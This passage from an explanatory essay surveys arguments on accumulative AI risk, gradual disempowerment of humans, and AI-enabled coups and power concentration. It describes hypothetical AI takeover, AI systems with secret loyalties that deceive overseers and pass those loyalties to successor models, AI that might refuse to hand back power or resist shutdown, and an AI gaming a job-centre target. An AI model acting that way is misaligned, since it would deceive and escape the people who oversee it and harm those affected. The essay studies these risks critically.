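Bales describes three ways a polycrisis could end in existential catastrophe. In extreme power concentration, a few people, companies or states gain so much power that the rest of the world can no longer restrain them. In systemic control loss, competition leads people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, until those systems shape society and no human is in charge. In AI takeover, AI systems seize power from a society that has become too weak or divided to stop them.

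The third of these is a decisive event at the end of an accumulative process. Bales argues that a polycrisis would make takeover easier, since AI systems might already hold much of the power and people would be less able to organise resistance. A system could then take over with less ability and less willingness to take risks than it would need today. The accumulative hypothesis might therefore describe the early stages of a process that ends in takeover.

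Other writers blend the categories further. Chin borrows the accumulative definition to describe "gradual loss of control", but models it as AI replacing workers until people cannot afford what they need to survive. This model does not require a sudden trigger.

### Why would the collapse be permanent?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or making recovery impossible. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, so a failure in one region can quickly spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did.

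Interconnection explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would last. Covid-19 disrupted economies and daily life around the world, yet societies mostly recovered. One could strengthen her reply by adding that when a society collapsed in the past, its neighbours often survived and could preserve its knowledge or resettle its land. A global collapse would leave no such neighbours. But the survivors would still have books, tools and farmland, and they would have centuries to rebuild.

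Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that, because people live in many places and in very different conditions, anyone who predicts extinction must explain why all attempts at intervention, survival and adaptation would fail. An argument for irreversible collapse, they say, must show that people would permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilisation, which need not have the same institutions or technology as today's. If people lost the internet and the banks but slowly rebuilt farms, schools and governments, that would be a terrible disaster but not an existential catastrophe.

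In the MISTER story, the engineered pathogens and the wars seem most likely to do permanent damage. But if one pathogen could kill everyone by itself, its release would be an abrupt, large-scale event much like those in the decisive hypothesis. The earlier harms might make the release more likely or the response worse, but they would not make the outcome permanent.

Bales's end points explain permanence better because they involve someone or something that could prevent recovery. People can rebuild a ruined city, but a dictator with autonomous weapons and AI surveillance could stop them from rebuilding a democracy. Even so, Bales says only that such a regime might destroy humanity's potential if it lasted.

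His account also contains a tension, since a polycrisis is supposed to weaken states but extreme power concentration seems to require strong ones. He answers that AI could strengthen some states while weakening others, or that coup leaders might take over a weak state and then build a strong one. Both are possible, but each adds a step to the argument.

### Reinforcement and repair

Harms can also provoke people to fix things. Bales gives the example of dramatic AI accidents that lead to careful regulation, which then reduces other harms. He also grants that governments might use AI to become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the opposite of a polycrisis, in which measures to make society more resilient reinforce one another. AI could help, for example, by detecting malicious software or improving forecasts of disasters.

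In the numerical example, the total damage depends on how much repair the harms provoke. If the shock leads the country to regain 20 of the 40 percentage points it lost, the total falls from 180 to 120, which is still twice the damage the harms would have done separately. If it regains all 40, the interaction disappears and the total is 60. If it improves its defences by 50 points, the total is only 30, half the damage the three harms would have done separately.

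Bales mostly sets repair aside because he is studying cases that go badly wrong, where he expects the harmful interactions to dominate. This is a reasonable way to study a danger, but he hasn't shown that reinforcement is more common than repair.

His four mechanisms do suggest when repair would fail. People have to notice a problem, agree on its cause and have the resources to deal with it, and those with power have to want to act. A polycrisis could undermine all four conditions, so Bales doubts it would leave people better protected against AI takeover, even if it made them more aware of the danger.

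The mechanisms probably work better for slow, hidden harms than for dramatic ones. A gradual loss of trust might go unrepaired for decades, but everybody would notice if a continent lost electricity. Elites would also lose much of their protection as the harm grew, since even a private hospital needs power and staff, and the staff need food. The most dangerous harms may therefore be those that stay tolerable for a long time while reducing society's ability to handle the next emergency.

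### Could the hypothesis turn out to be false?

Kasirzadeh also discusses the objection that the accumulative model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. She replies that recognising this complexity helps researchers decide what to monitor, and she recommends computer simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

This reply describes research that people have yet to do. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and which warning signs would show that society was close to one. She draws the accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for temporary recoveries, so a good year fits the hypothesis about as well as a bad one. As the hypothesis stands, hardly anything that happened before a collapse would clearly count against it.

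Narrower claims can be tested, however. If AI harms are reducing society's capacity to respond, recovery from similar shocks should slow as the harms build up. For example, hospitals might take longer to reopen after comparable cyberattacks, especially in countries where inequality had risen or trust had fallen. Faster reopening would be evidence against INTERACTION.

Such evidence would be hard to gather. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use "accumulative" more narrowly, for risks that develop through repeated use of AI, whether or not they could end in existential catastrophe. They imagine someone who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every answer may be sympathetic and plausible, but over many conversations the answers might make it harder for that person to consider other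 explanations.

A safety tester who read any one of those answers would find nothing wrong. If the user became isolated, the assistant might have contributed, or the user might have turned to it because they were already lonely. Researchers would also have to decide which changes to measure, over how long, and compared with what. Li and colleagues warn that these difficulties do not show the harm is absent. They also stress that repeated use is not harmful in itself and that a later response can correct an earlier mistake.

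Some researchers have started to look for suitable measures. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) aims to define measurable indicators of how AI companies affect society's resilience to risks from AI agents. It considers, among other factors, how widely a company's products have spread, since wider use exposes more of society to their failures. This measures exposure, but testing the accumulative hypothesis also requires evidence about recovery.

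### How much do Kasirzadeh and Bales claim?

Bales claims only that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve further study. He compares his work to NASA's mission planning, in which engineers investigate how a mission could fail without first proving that it will. He does not claim that such a catastrophe is more likely than not, or even that he has shown the risk calls for action.

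Kasirzadeh goes slightly further, saying there is "no inherent reason" to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. She may be right, but both could still be very unlikely. They have different weak points. The decisive path depends on an AI system far more powerful than any that exists, though such a system could plausibly make its victory permanent. The accumulative path begins with harms that are much easier to believe in, but becomes doubtful near the end. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, evidence for one step doesn't necessarily support the others. A rise in AI-enabled cyberattacks, for example, would be little evidence of whether societies could recover from a global collapse.

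The two hypotheses also call for different precautions. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends that separate bodies monitor different parts of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they track threats to the whole banking system. An electricity regulator might then postpone a risky software upgrade after learning that the country's hospitals were already struggling with cyberattacks.

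## Can humanity lose control without anyone taking it?

In one of the endings Bales describes for a polycrisis, people have handed so many decisions to AI systems that no human is in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without a crisis. Shops might stay stocked and elections might run on schedule while people slowly lost their influence over the economy, culture and the state. No AI system would have to plan this or even want power.

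The argument starts from the claim that institutions serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because institutions need human work. AI could do that work, and any company or country that kept using people when AI was better would fall behind its competitors. An institution that no longer needed people would have less reason to serve them, and losing influence in one part of society would make it harder for people to keep it in the others. Eventually people might have no say in what happened and might even struggle to feed themselves.

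### Why institutions have needed people

A woman can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas, mostly working for their own benefit, bring it to her. She can pay for it because she earns money from her own work. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and that the share of national income going to labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. Because people do most of the producing and buying, the economy largely makes what they want.

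States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, argue that this need helped make governments more responsive. A government that wanted skilled workers and a willing army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police, and they can refuse orders.

Ideas and customs compete to spread, and harmful ones often succeed. But an ideology that ruined the communities holding it has tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could write, spread and respond to propaganda, an ideology might flourish even while it ruined its human followers.

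Kulveit and colleagues call voting, strikes and boycotts explicit ways of keeping institutions in line with what people want. Institutions' need for human work does the same implicitly. People can easily overlook the implicit kind because nobody has seen a society without it.

They claim only that the need for people limited how badly institutions could treat them, not that institutions have been just. The limit was often very loose. Slaveholders, for example, depended on the work of enslaved people and used violence to get it. Being useful therefore protects people's agency mainly when they can withhold their work, which is why strikes and conscientious objection matter so much to the argument.

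### Why people would hand over the work

Earlier machines mostly took over narrow tasks, and workers moved to other tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could increasingly do both, leaving people with fewer tasks to move to.

They describe several pressures to hand work and decisions over to AI. Companies that insist on close human oversight may be slower than their rivals. A human expert needs years of training, but a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers must also pay human workers a minimum wage and make social security contributions for them, while AI has few equivalent costs.

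Expectations about AI could speed up the change. A student who thinks AI will soon do most accountancy has less reason to train as an accountant, and firms have less reason to hire trainees. Ten years later there may be too few accountants to do the work, even if AI turns out to be worse at it than expected.

Governments face similar pressure from rival countries, especially in defence. In private life, AI companions can offer more patience and affection than most friends have time for. Once much of social life happens through AI, anyone who refuses to use it may miss out on a lot.

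Some of this loss of control should be visible in the labour market, most clearly as a lasting fall in labour's share of national income. The share's stability so far, through a century in which electricity, tractors and computers all spread, is evidence against the argument. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines did not compete with people across nearly all mental work. They may be right, but then there is no direct historical precedent for what they predict.

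Job losses in particular occupations would be weaker evidence, because translators who lost their jobs might become nurses and earn just as much. Anthropic says AI already writes most of its code, but a company can give a task to AI and still hire more people.

Rising wages would not refute the argument either. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages fit the early part of that model as well as they fit a future in which people keep their place in the economy. Other measures would therefore help, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI's share of national income and the fraction of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems.

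### A state that no longer lives on wages

Some oil-rich countries already get much of their revenue without taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues use them to show how a government can become less answerable to its people when it needs them less.

A hypothetical country's government raises 100 billion crowns a year, 90 billion from taxes on wages and 10 billion from taxes on AI companies' profits. Twenty years later it raises 300 billion, 30 billion from wages and 270 billion from AI profits. Spending on citizens has risen from 60 billion to 150 billion. The hospitals are better, and everyone receives a monthly payment.

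At the start, a general strike that halved the revenue from wages would have cost the government 45% of its income, but twenty years later it would cost only 5%. Over the same period, the share of government income that companies could remove by moving half their profits abroad rises from 5% to 45%. A finance minister who used to worry about the unions will therefore worry about the companies instead.

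Schools have lost their economic justification too. They used to help pay for themselves because pupils grew up to earn taxable wages. Now a new power station for data centres brings in more revenue than a new school, so the case for schools has to rest on how they benefit children.

Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. People keep their wealth and may even get richer, but their influence shrinks compared with that of AI systems. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy around them is rich. The invented country could reach that stage if AI companies outbid its citizens for land and electricity, and the government depended too much on the companies to intervene. In Bales's terms, relative disempowerment is mainly disenfranchisement, while absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation.

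The citizens can still vote, and a government might obey the result out of habit or respect for the law. But governments also obey because officials, taxpayers and soldiers might otherwise stop cooperating. AI administrators and autonomous weapons would remove much of that threat. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let a government stop protests before they grew.

Norway is a partial counterexample. It has earned a lot from oil for decades and is still a healthy democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil. So institutions can survive a change in where the state's money comes from. But Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse, police and fight, so its experience doesn't show what would happen if a state needed hardly anybody.

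### How one loss leads to another

Different parts of society might protect each other. The state could tax AI companies, and an angry public could vote out a government that served those companies too eagerly. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can also influence the state and the public. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to affect both government policy and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same, and would have every reason to argue against rules that reduced their profits.

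Repairing one part of society can also strain another. If the state replaces lost wages with a monthly payment, it solves an economic problem but gains the power to stop the payment. If it regulates AI-generated propaganda, officials gain more control over what citizens hear. Letting citizens vote directly on more issues would give them more control over the state, but also make the state more vulnerable to anyone who could manipulate public opinion.

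Whether a remedy backfires depends more on its details than this suggests. A payment that ministers can cancel gives them much more leverage over citizens than shares that citizens own outright do. Kulveit and colleagues show that remedies can backfire, but not that they usually will.

### Getting what people can measure

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned of a related danger. In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he said that machine learning would improve people's ability to "get what we can measure", and that this could cause a slow catastrophe. People often use a measurable proxy for something they care about, such as exam results for education or reported crimes for safety. The harder an institution pursues the proxy, the more the difference between the proxy and the real goal matters.

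Suppose a public job centre has a target for reducing the number of people who claim unemployment benefit. Finding a claimant a job takes 20 hours of work, while making the paperwork so unpleasant that a claimant gives up takes two. With 1,000 hours, the centre can find jobs for 50 people or drive 500 off benefits.

Human staff might do some of the second, but many would be ashamed of it, and few would search methodically for the most discouraging form. An AI system with the same target could test thousands of forms. The minister would then see claims falling ten times as fast, and the people who knew what had gone wrong would no longer be registered with the centre.

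This resembles the boat-racing system that earned points by going in circles, except that here the whole institution makes the mistake. The AI system does what the job centre asked, the job centre meets the minister's target, and the minister can show voters a better number. Aligning the system more closely with the job centre's instructions would not help the unemployed.

People do correct bad measures. A journalist might interview some of the 500, and the minister might set a new target. The catastrophe Christiano describes would happen only if people kept making these corrections too late. That is more likely if institutions change faster than people can investigate them, or if journalists and inspectors rely on AI systems that also have bad targets.

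Christiano also warned that training can produce "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence, much as competition does in economies and ecosystems. For example, if every ministry kept whichever software scored best, software that happened to influence the scoring would tend to spread, even if nobody intended this and the software did not reason about power. He thought such patterns might come to dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns, so the slow catastrophe he described could end abruptly.

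### A committee loses its seats

Loss of influence is hard to track because no single step looks important. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to measure this loss with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

In social choice theory, a coalition is decisive if the group must choose one option over another whenever every member of the coalition prefers it. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

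A five-person planning committee that votes by majority has ten minimal coalitions, one for each way of choosing three members. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace the committee's members.

| Seats held by AI | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed minimal coalitions | All-AI minimal coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
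| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The minimal coalitions always have three members, but their composition changes quickly as AI systems replace people. The first replacement leaves people with four of the five seats but reduces the number of all-human coalitions from ten to four. After the third replacement, people can no longer win a vote without an AI system's support.

These counts assume that the AI members vote independently. If they are copies of one model and always agree, the third replacement gives that model complete control, and the two remaining people's votes can no longer change the outcome.

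Moon and Boudreaux identify such a situation as the formal end state of lost agency, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. It resembles a result by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who showed that if a finite group ranks three or more options in a way that meets certain reasonable-looking conditions, one member must be a dictator, whose preferences always win.

A single minimal coalition is not always a sign of trouble, however. If a jury must be unanimous to convict, the only coalition that can secure a conviction is all twelve jurors. A human dictator would also fit the description of the end state. Anyone using the model to study AI therefore has to look at how many coalitions there are and who belongs to them.

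The model includes three ways for people to lose agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power. Replacing a human committee member with an AI system does both at once, but AI systems can also gain power without anyone leaving. If the committee kept its five people and added four AI members, only one of its 126 minimal coalitions would be entirely human.

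The third way is agenda control, in which AI systems shape the options that people see. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three. Suppose all five committee members are human, but an AI system reduces forty building proposals to a shortlist of three. All ten minimal coalitions are still human, yet the committee may never see a proposal that every member would have preferred. Counting coalitions only for the shortlisted proposals would not reveal this problem.

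The model also counts a person who always follows an AI system's advice as a human decision-maker. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system handles. None of these trends is conclusive on its own. A committee might rarely override its AI adviser because the members have stopped thinking, or because the advice is good.

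### When is the loss permanent?

People can lose almost all their influence and still get it back. Spaniards had almost no say in their government under Franco, but they built a democracy within a few years of his death. The country still had people who could run parties, courts and newspapers, and the state still needed their cooperation.

Sienicki and Sienicki therefore define permanent disempowerment as a state in which humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation and has also lost any realistic means of restoring it. Delegating decisions to AI does not meet the second condition if people can still replace the systems and change the arrangement.

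Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse the loss. The AI systems in control might not agree to give power back. People might no longer have the skills to use it, as happened at the benefits ministry that had dismissed its caseworkers. And AI systems might be involved in so many decisions that removing them would be extremely expensive and complicated.

Two committees with three AI members each could look identical in the table and differ in all these respects. The first keeps trained human substitutes, who decide a sample of cases every month, and parliament can dismiss its AI members by passing an ordinary law. The second has no substitutes, keeps its records in a form people cannot read, and needs a majority of its own members to approve any change in membership. Humans could regain control of the first committee next month, but might never regain control of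 the second.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if AI began to erode it faster. To do so, organisations would need to keep enough human expertise, institutional knowledge and working arrangements for deliberation. They could, for example, switch off a committee's AI members for a week each year and record how long the backlog takes to clear. This could show whether people still had the skills, but not whether a powerful AI system would resist being switched off for good.

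Kulveit and colleagues claim that gradual disempowerment could become effectively irreversible. Their best reason is that it would weaken people's usual remedies at the same time. A population that cannot strike, protest or understand the law has few ways to regain control. But for disempowerment to be irreversible, all these remedies would have to fail in every country, or the countries that kept them would have to be too weak to help the rest. Competition between countries is supposed to ensure this, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that societies with more human control will always fall behind.

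### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, imagine a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In both accounts, feedback only makes matters worse. Jedlička sees this as a kind of technological determinism, in which technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's comparison of an invention to an open door, which people can still decide whether to walk through.

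People also respond to what they expect AI to do. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and make it fail. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI might similarly strike or vote to ban it before that happens. Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for a sharp break in social life caused by people anticipating very advanced AI, whether or not it ever arrives.

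Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't. This conclusion is hasty, because societies have often restrained competition. Factory owners once gained an advantage by employing children, and many countries eventually banned the practice.

But those bans passed while factories still needed the adults who demanded them. In the country that came to live on AI profits, a general strike would have been a serious threat at the start but only a nuisance twenty years later. People have the most power to resist before the harm is obvious, and if they wait until rents are unaffordable, they may have little left to bargain with.

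Conflict could also speed up the process. A government that fears riots has an extra reason to buy autonomous police drones. Jedlička does not argue that opposition would make the future safe, and says that processes such as lock-in, where early choices become hard to reverse, could shape that future. The criticism is therefore a better argument that the change would not be smooth than that people would keep their influence.

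### Ownership and collusion

The economist Tyler Cowen considers Kulveit and colleagues' argument one of the smarter ones he has seen, but is "very far from convinced". In his Marginal Revolution post *Gradual Empowerment?*, he asks when humans were ever in control. Nobody steers the world economy, for instance.

The argument requires only that people have some influence to lose, not that anyone has ever been in control. A wheat farmer doesn't control the price of bread, but she has some influence over it as long as bakers need farmers. She would lose that influence if machines grew all the wheat on land that other machines owned.

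Cowen also sees no reason to think AI systems will collude against people. He doubts that Chinese and American systems would cooperate much, and points out that although one person would be helpless against a society united against him, societies hardly ever unite in that way. This is a reasonable objection to some takeover stories, but Kulveit and colleagues say disempowerment could happen without any coordinated attempt to gain power. Rival companies can each replace their staff without agreeing on anything, just as competing manufacturers put American horses out of work.

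Cowen is more convincing on ownership. He expects AI to be fairly decentralised, with many human owners, and developers were already copying DeepSeek, a Chinese model, for very little money. If ordinary people owned the AI companies, they would receive the profits and could keep spending them on things people want.

Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply in which Beren Millidge observes that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment, since many aristocrats lost influence but stayed comfortable. Ownership might therefore protect people's standard of living for a long time. It would protect their influence less if AI systems ran the companies and shareholders could not follow what the systems were doing. It would also protect only those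 who owned something, and if a few people owned nearly all the AI, that would raise the separate problem of power concentration.

### Would loyal AI assistants protect people?

Perhaps everyone could have a personal AI system that understood and defended their interests. People would then be represented even in markets and government offices that moved too fast for them. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their suggestions, but they do not think aligning individual systems would be enough.

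An AI assistant that tries to do what its user wants might still reduce the user's agency. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) describes a toy simulation in which an AI suggests actions to a person and can also change how valuable those actions are. The AI ended up removing every option except those the person was most likely to approve. When the simulation penalised the AI for reducing the person's future agency, it kept more options open. This shows that an assistant can reduce agency in this way under simple assumptions, though real assistants may have far less power over people's options.

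Even a perfect assistant would face problems that no user can solve alone. Suppose Maria's assistant tells her to move her savings into a fund that invests in fully automated companies, because it earns 9% a year and her current fund earns 5%. If ten million assistants give the same advice, companies that employ people will find it harder to raise money, including Maria's employer. She would lose her job even if she ignored the advice, so her assistant is right to recommend the fund.

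The same assistants might make cooperation easier. Ten million people cannot negotiate with each other, but their assistants could perhaps draft an agreement to keep investing in companies that employ people, check that everyone complied and penalise those who cheated. Much depends on whether such agreements become easier or harder to reach when everyone has very capable AI. Companies and governments would have capable assistants too, and might use them to get around the agreement.

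An assistant also needs something to bargain with. A brilliant lawyer can do much less for a client who has nothing the other side wants than for one who could walk away from the deal. Maria's assistant could probably negotiate better terms for her while employers still need her work than after they stop needing it.

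## Could AI shift power from most people to a few?

In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence to AI systems that nobody fully directs. But a few people might instead keep firm control of the AI systems, and everyone else would then lose influence to those few people.

A small group might use AI to seize power, or might become so much richer and better informed than everyone else that it would have power without seizing it. Political philosophers also worry about the power that governments and companies already exercise through algorithms.

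### Why rulers have needed other people

A few people can rarely seize a country by themselves, because rulers need soldiers, officials and workers. David Hume observed in the 1740s that an emperor might drive his subjects like animals but had to win over his own guards. Guards can also refuse orders, as an elite KGB unit did when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991. The unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

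Plots that need many people are also hard to hide. If 300 people must know about a coup in advance, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the plot has only about a 5% chance of staying secret. If only five people must know, the chance is about 95%.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI could end rulers' dependence on other people. For this to happen, AI systems would have to do the work of soldiers and officials and obey orders a human would refuse. Systems that can do the work won't necessarily obey such orders. A robot that rejected every illegal order would be harder to recruit for a coup than a soldier, whom a plotter can frighten or bribe. Forethought accepts that AI systems won't be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, and expects public pressure to make them follow the law. The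 risk therefore depends largely on whom developers build the systems to obey.

Copying AI systems makes this choice more important. Soldiers decide partly for themselves, so a tenth soldier may refuse a bad order that the first nine obeyed. A thousand copies of one AI system would probably all obey or all refuse.

### How a coup might work

Forethought identifies three risk factors. AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader, which Forethought calls singular loyalty. They might have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. In all three cases, Forethought assumes AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025.

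A case of singular loyalty, loosely based on Forethought's scenarios, might go like this. A democracy fears a hostile neighbour, so its army buys robots that can replace infantry. The president, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey him. The designers train them to follow both the law and the president but, in their hurry, never settle which takes priority. Three years later, the president loses an election and alleges fraud. His AI advisers draft a plausible argument that an emergency decree lets him stay in office. He orders the robots to close parliament, and they comply. When civil servants go on strike, he replaces them with AI systems.

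A coup would not require a fully automated army. Forethought points out that a few battalions have carried out successful coups when they could keep other forces from intervening, so a few thousand robots in the capital might be enough if human troops elsewhere hesitated.

The plan's weakness is that judges, generals and opposition politicians would know whose orders the robots followed and would have three years to object. A secret loyalty avoids this problem. The head of an AI company who had replaced most of his engineers with obedient AI systems could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including the ones that eventually control the army's robots.

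However, a secret loyalty works only if it goes undetected. Forethought says that in 2025 developers could train AI systems to deceive users about their intentions, but only in basic ways that were easy to discover. Detection methods will improve too. The danger is greatest if one company is so far ahead that nobody else has the expertise to check its work, which is why exclusive access makes secret loyalties more worrying.

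Forethought recommends several precautions, such as having independent auditors look for hidden loyalties. An army could buy its robots from several companies, so that one compromised supplier could not control them all, and could require several officials to approve important orders. Training the robots to put the law first would also help, but in a constitutional crisis people disagree about what the law is. The robots could stay in their barracks until the courts had ruled, though doing nothing might favour whoever already held the parliament building.

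Making AI more obedient would not remove this threat and could make it worse, because the methods that stop an AI system from pursuing its own goals might also make it reliably help someone seize power. A would-be dictator who doubted that the robots would keep obeying might not risk a coup. Someone who wrongly trusted them might seize power and then lose it to them.

### Concentration without a plot

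Power could also concentrate without anyone breaking the law. Bales points out that AI could reduce what people earn from work relative to what they earn from capital, such as shares, land and machines. Since a minority of people own most capital, incomes would become more unequal.

Suppose the richest tenth of a country's people receive 30% of all wages and 80% of all income from capital. If wages make up 60% of national income, this group receives half of the total. If automation reduces wages to 20% of national income, the group's share rises to 70%, even if nobody in it does anything differently. But if the same people received only 10% of capital income, automation would reduce their share from 22% to 14%. The effect of automation on inequality therefore depends heavily on who owns the capital.

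Unequal access to AI could matter as much as unequal wealth. Companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that these companies might acquire abilities once associated with states, such as advanced intelligence analysis and cyberweapons, without the checks that democracies place on governments. A company could also gain power over a government unintentionally if the government depended on its AI for critical operations. For example, a minister would hesitate to fine a company whose AI was needed to run the country's air defences.

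A country could also turn a small lead into a large one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that this can happen even if two countries follow the same path. Suppose each country's economy grows from 100 to 110, 130, 200 and then 500 in successive years, because AI keeps speeding up growth. A country one year ahead is at first 10% richer than its rival. The gap then widens to 18%, 54% and 150%, although the rival is still only a year behind. With steady growth of 10% a year, the gap would have stayed at 10%.

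Surveillance could help whoever is ahead stay ahead. East Germany's secret police employed around 90,000 people to watch a population of about 16 million, and any of them could have warned a suspect or leaked a file. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance, and notes that surveillance is also expanding outside authoritarian states. Cheap AI labour would also let governments fully use powers they already have. A tax office that has the staff to audit one return in a hundred could use AI to audit every return, or all those from people who donate to the opposition.

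In *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours career guide, Rose Hadshar of Forethought argues that wealth, control of institutions and control of information could reinforce one another. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes an America in which people still vote and elect whoever offers the most attractive material benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Voters accept this because they are getting richer.

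This last scenario resembles gradual disempowerment, except that a small group of humans benefits from it and could choose to stop it. A remedy is therefore easier to imagine, since others could negotiate with the oligarchs or prosecute them, but the oligarchs would have a strong reason to resist.

### When would it be an existential catastrophe?

A coup in one country would be a disaster, but other countries could survive it and might help reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same test to power concentration as to extinction and ask why the available ways of correcting it would fail.

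80,000 Hours explains why the usual checks on a dictator's power might fail. Strikes would have lost their force, as in gradual disempowerment. AI systems might go on enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death. And a regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies to bring it down. That last condition is hard to meet, and Hadshar acknowledges that seizing one government might still be a long way from making all the important decisions about the future.

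Lasting forever is also much harder for a regime than lasting a long time. If a regime has a 1% chance of falling each year, it has about a 37% chance of lasting a century but less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. If AI reduced the yearly chance of collapse to 0.01%, the regime would have a 95% chance of lasting five centuries. To be permanent, it would have to keep that risk extremely low through every change in technology and every quarrel among its rulers.

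Extreme power concentration would have to last and also destroy humanity's potential. Bales thinks it could easily lead to widespread suffering, and would at least probably rule out a highly positive future. Hadshar considers some reasons for doubt. AI might make even powerless people rich, and a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to torture dissidents and might even be kind.

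On the republican view of freedom, people under a kind ruler would still be dominated, because the ruler could stop being kind at any time. As with disenfranchisement, people disagree about whether domination alone would destroy humanity's potential. A less controversial concern is that a permanent regime could make its mistakes permanent. If Victorian rulers had been able to entrench their moral views for ever, later generations could not have corrected them.

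### Power that people cannot follow or contest

Some philosophers think algorithms raise a problem of power long before anyone could use AI to take control by force. John Danaher calls rule by algorithms "algocracy", and in 2016 he argued that it threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, meaning, roughly, the moral right to impose them on people.

Danaher adapts David Estlund's argument against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund holds that being right about what to do doesn't entitle someone to rule, because other people could reasonably reject that person's claim to know better. Danaher argues that an algorithm could make better decisions than officials and still lack legitimacy if the people subject to it could not understand its reasoning or take part in the process.

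Danaher considers two responses. People could resist by keeping algorithms out of important decisions, but they would lose the benefits. Or they could accommodate the algorithms by finding ways to understand and work with them, but human understanding might not keep up. He doubts that either response will work without sacrificing other things people value.

The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to help select childcare benefit claims for checks, and it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. Many had to repay large sums and struggled to find out what they had supposedly done wrong. The algorithm was only part of the problem, since officials and courts also applied the rules very harshly. People could still contest the system, but it took years of harm before journalists, lawyers and members of parliament exposed the scandal and the government resigned in January 2021.

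One could object that human government is opaque too, since few citizens understand how a central bank sets interest rates. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 handbook, describes a comparison by Bertsou and colleagues, who find that experts and AI both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but that AI can make decisions harder to understand and question. This is a difference of degree, but it could be large. A parliamentary committee can ask a central banker why she raised rates, and other economists can say whether her answer makes sense.

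Seth Lazar argues that good results are not enough to justify power. It also matters how people exercise it and whether they have the proper authority to do so. Suppose a company's AI system decides which streets a city's police patrol. It might reduce burglaries but still target some neighbourhoods on flimsy evidence and offer residents no way to appeal. Even if the company fixed those faults, residents could reasonably ask why a private company, rather than their elected council, should decide where police patrol.

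Lazar also requires publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell that those in power are acting legitimately and with proper authority. Privately giving each person the police stop an explanation would therefore not be enough, because voters also need to know what the police are doing in their name. The council must be able to explain how the system reaches decisions and how anyone can challenge them, though not every voter need be able to read the code.

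*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes rules that would help, including laws that make emergency AI systems expire automatically and independent boards that can withdraw permission for a system. An expiry date would make the council defend the patrol system in public every few years. But a board would be of little use if the police no longer knew how to plan patrols themselves and so depended on the system, as the benefits ministry did after dismissing its caseworkers.

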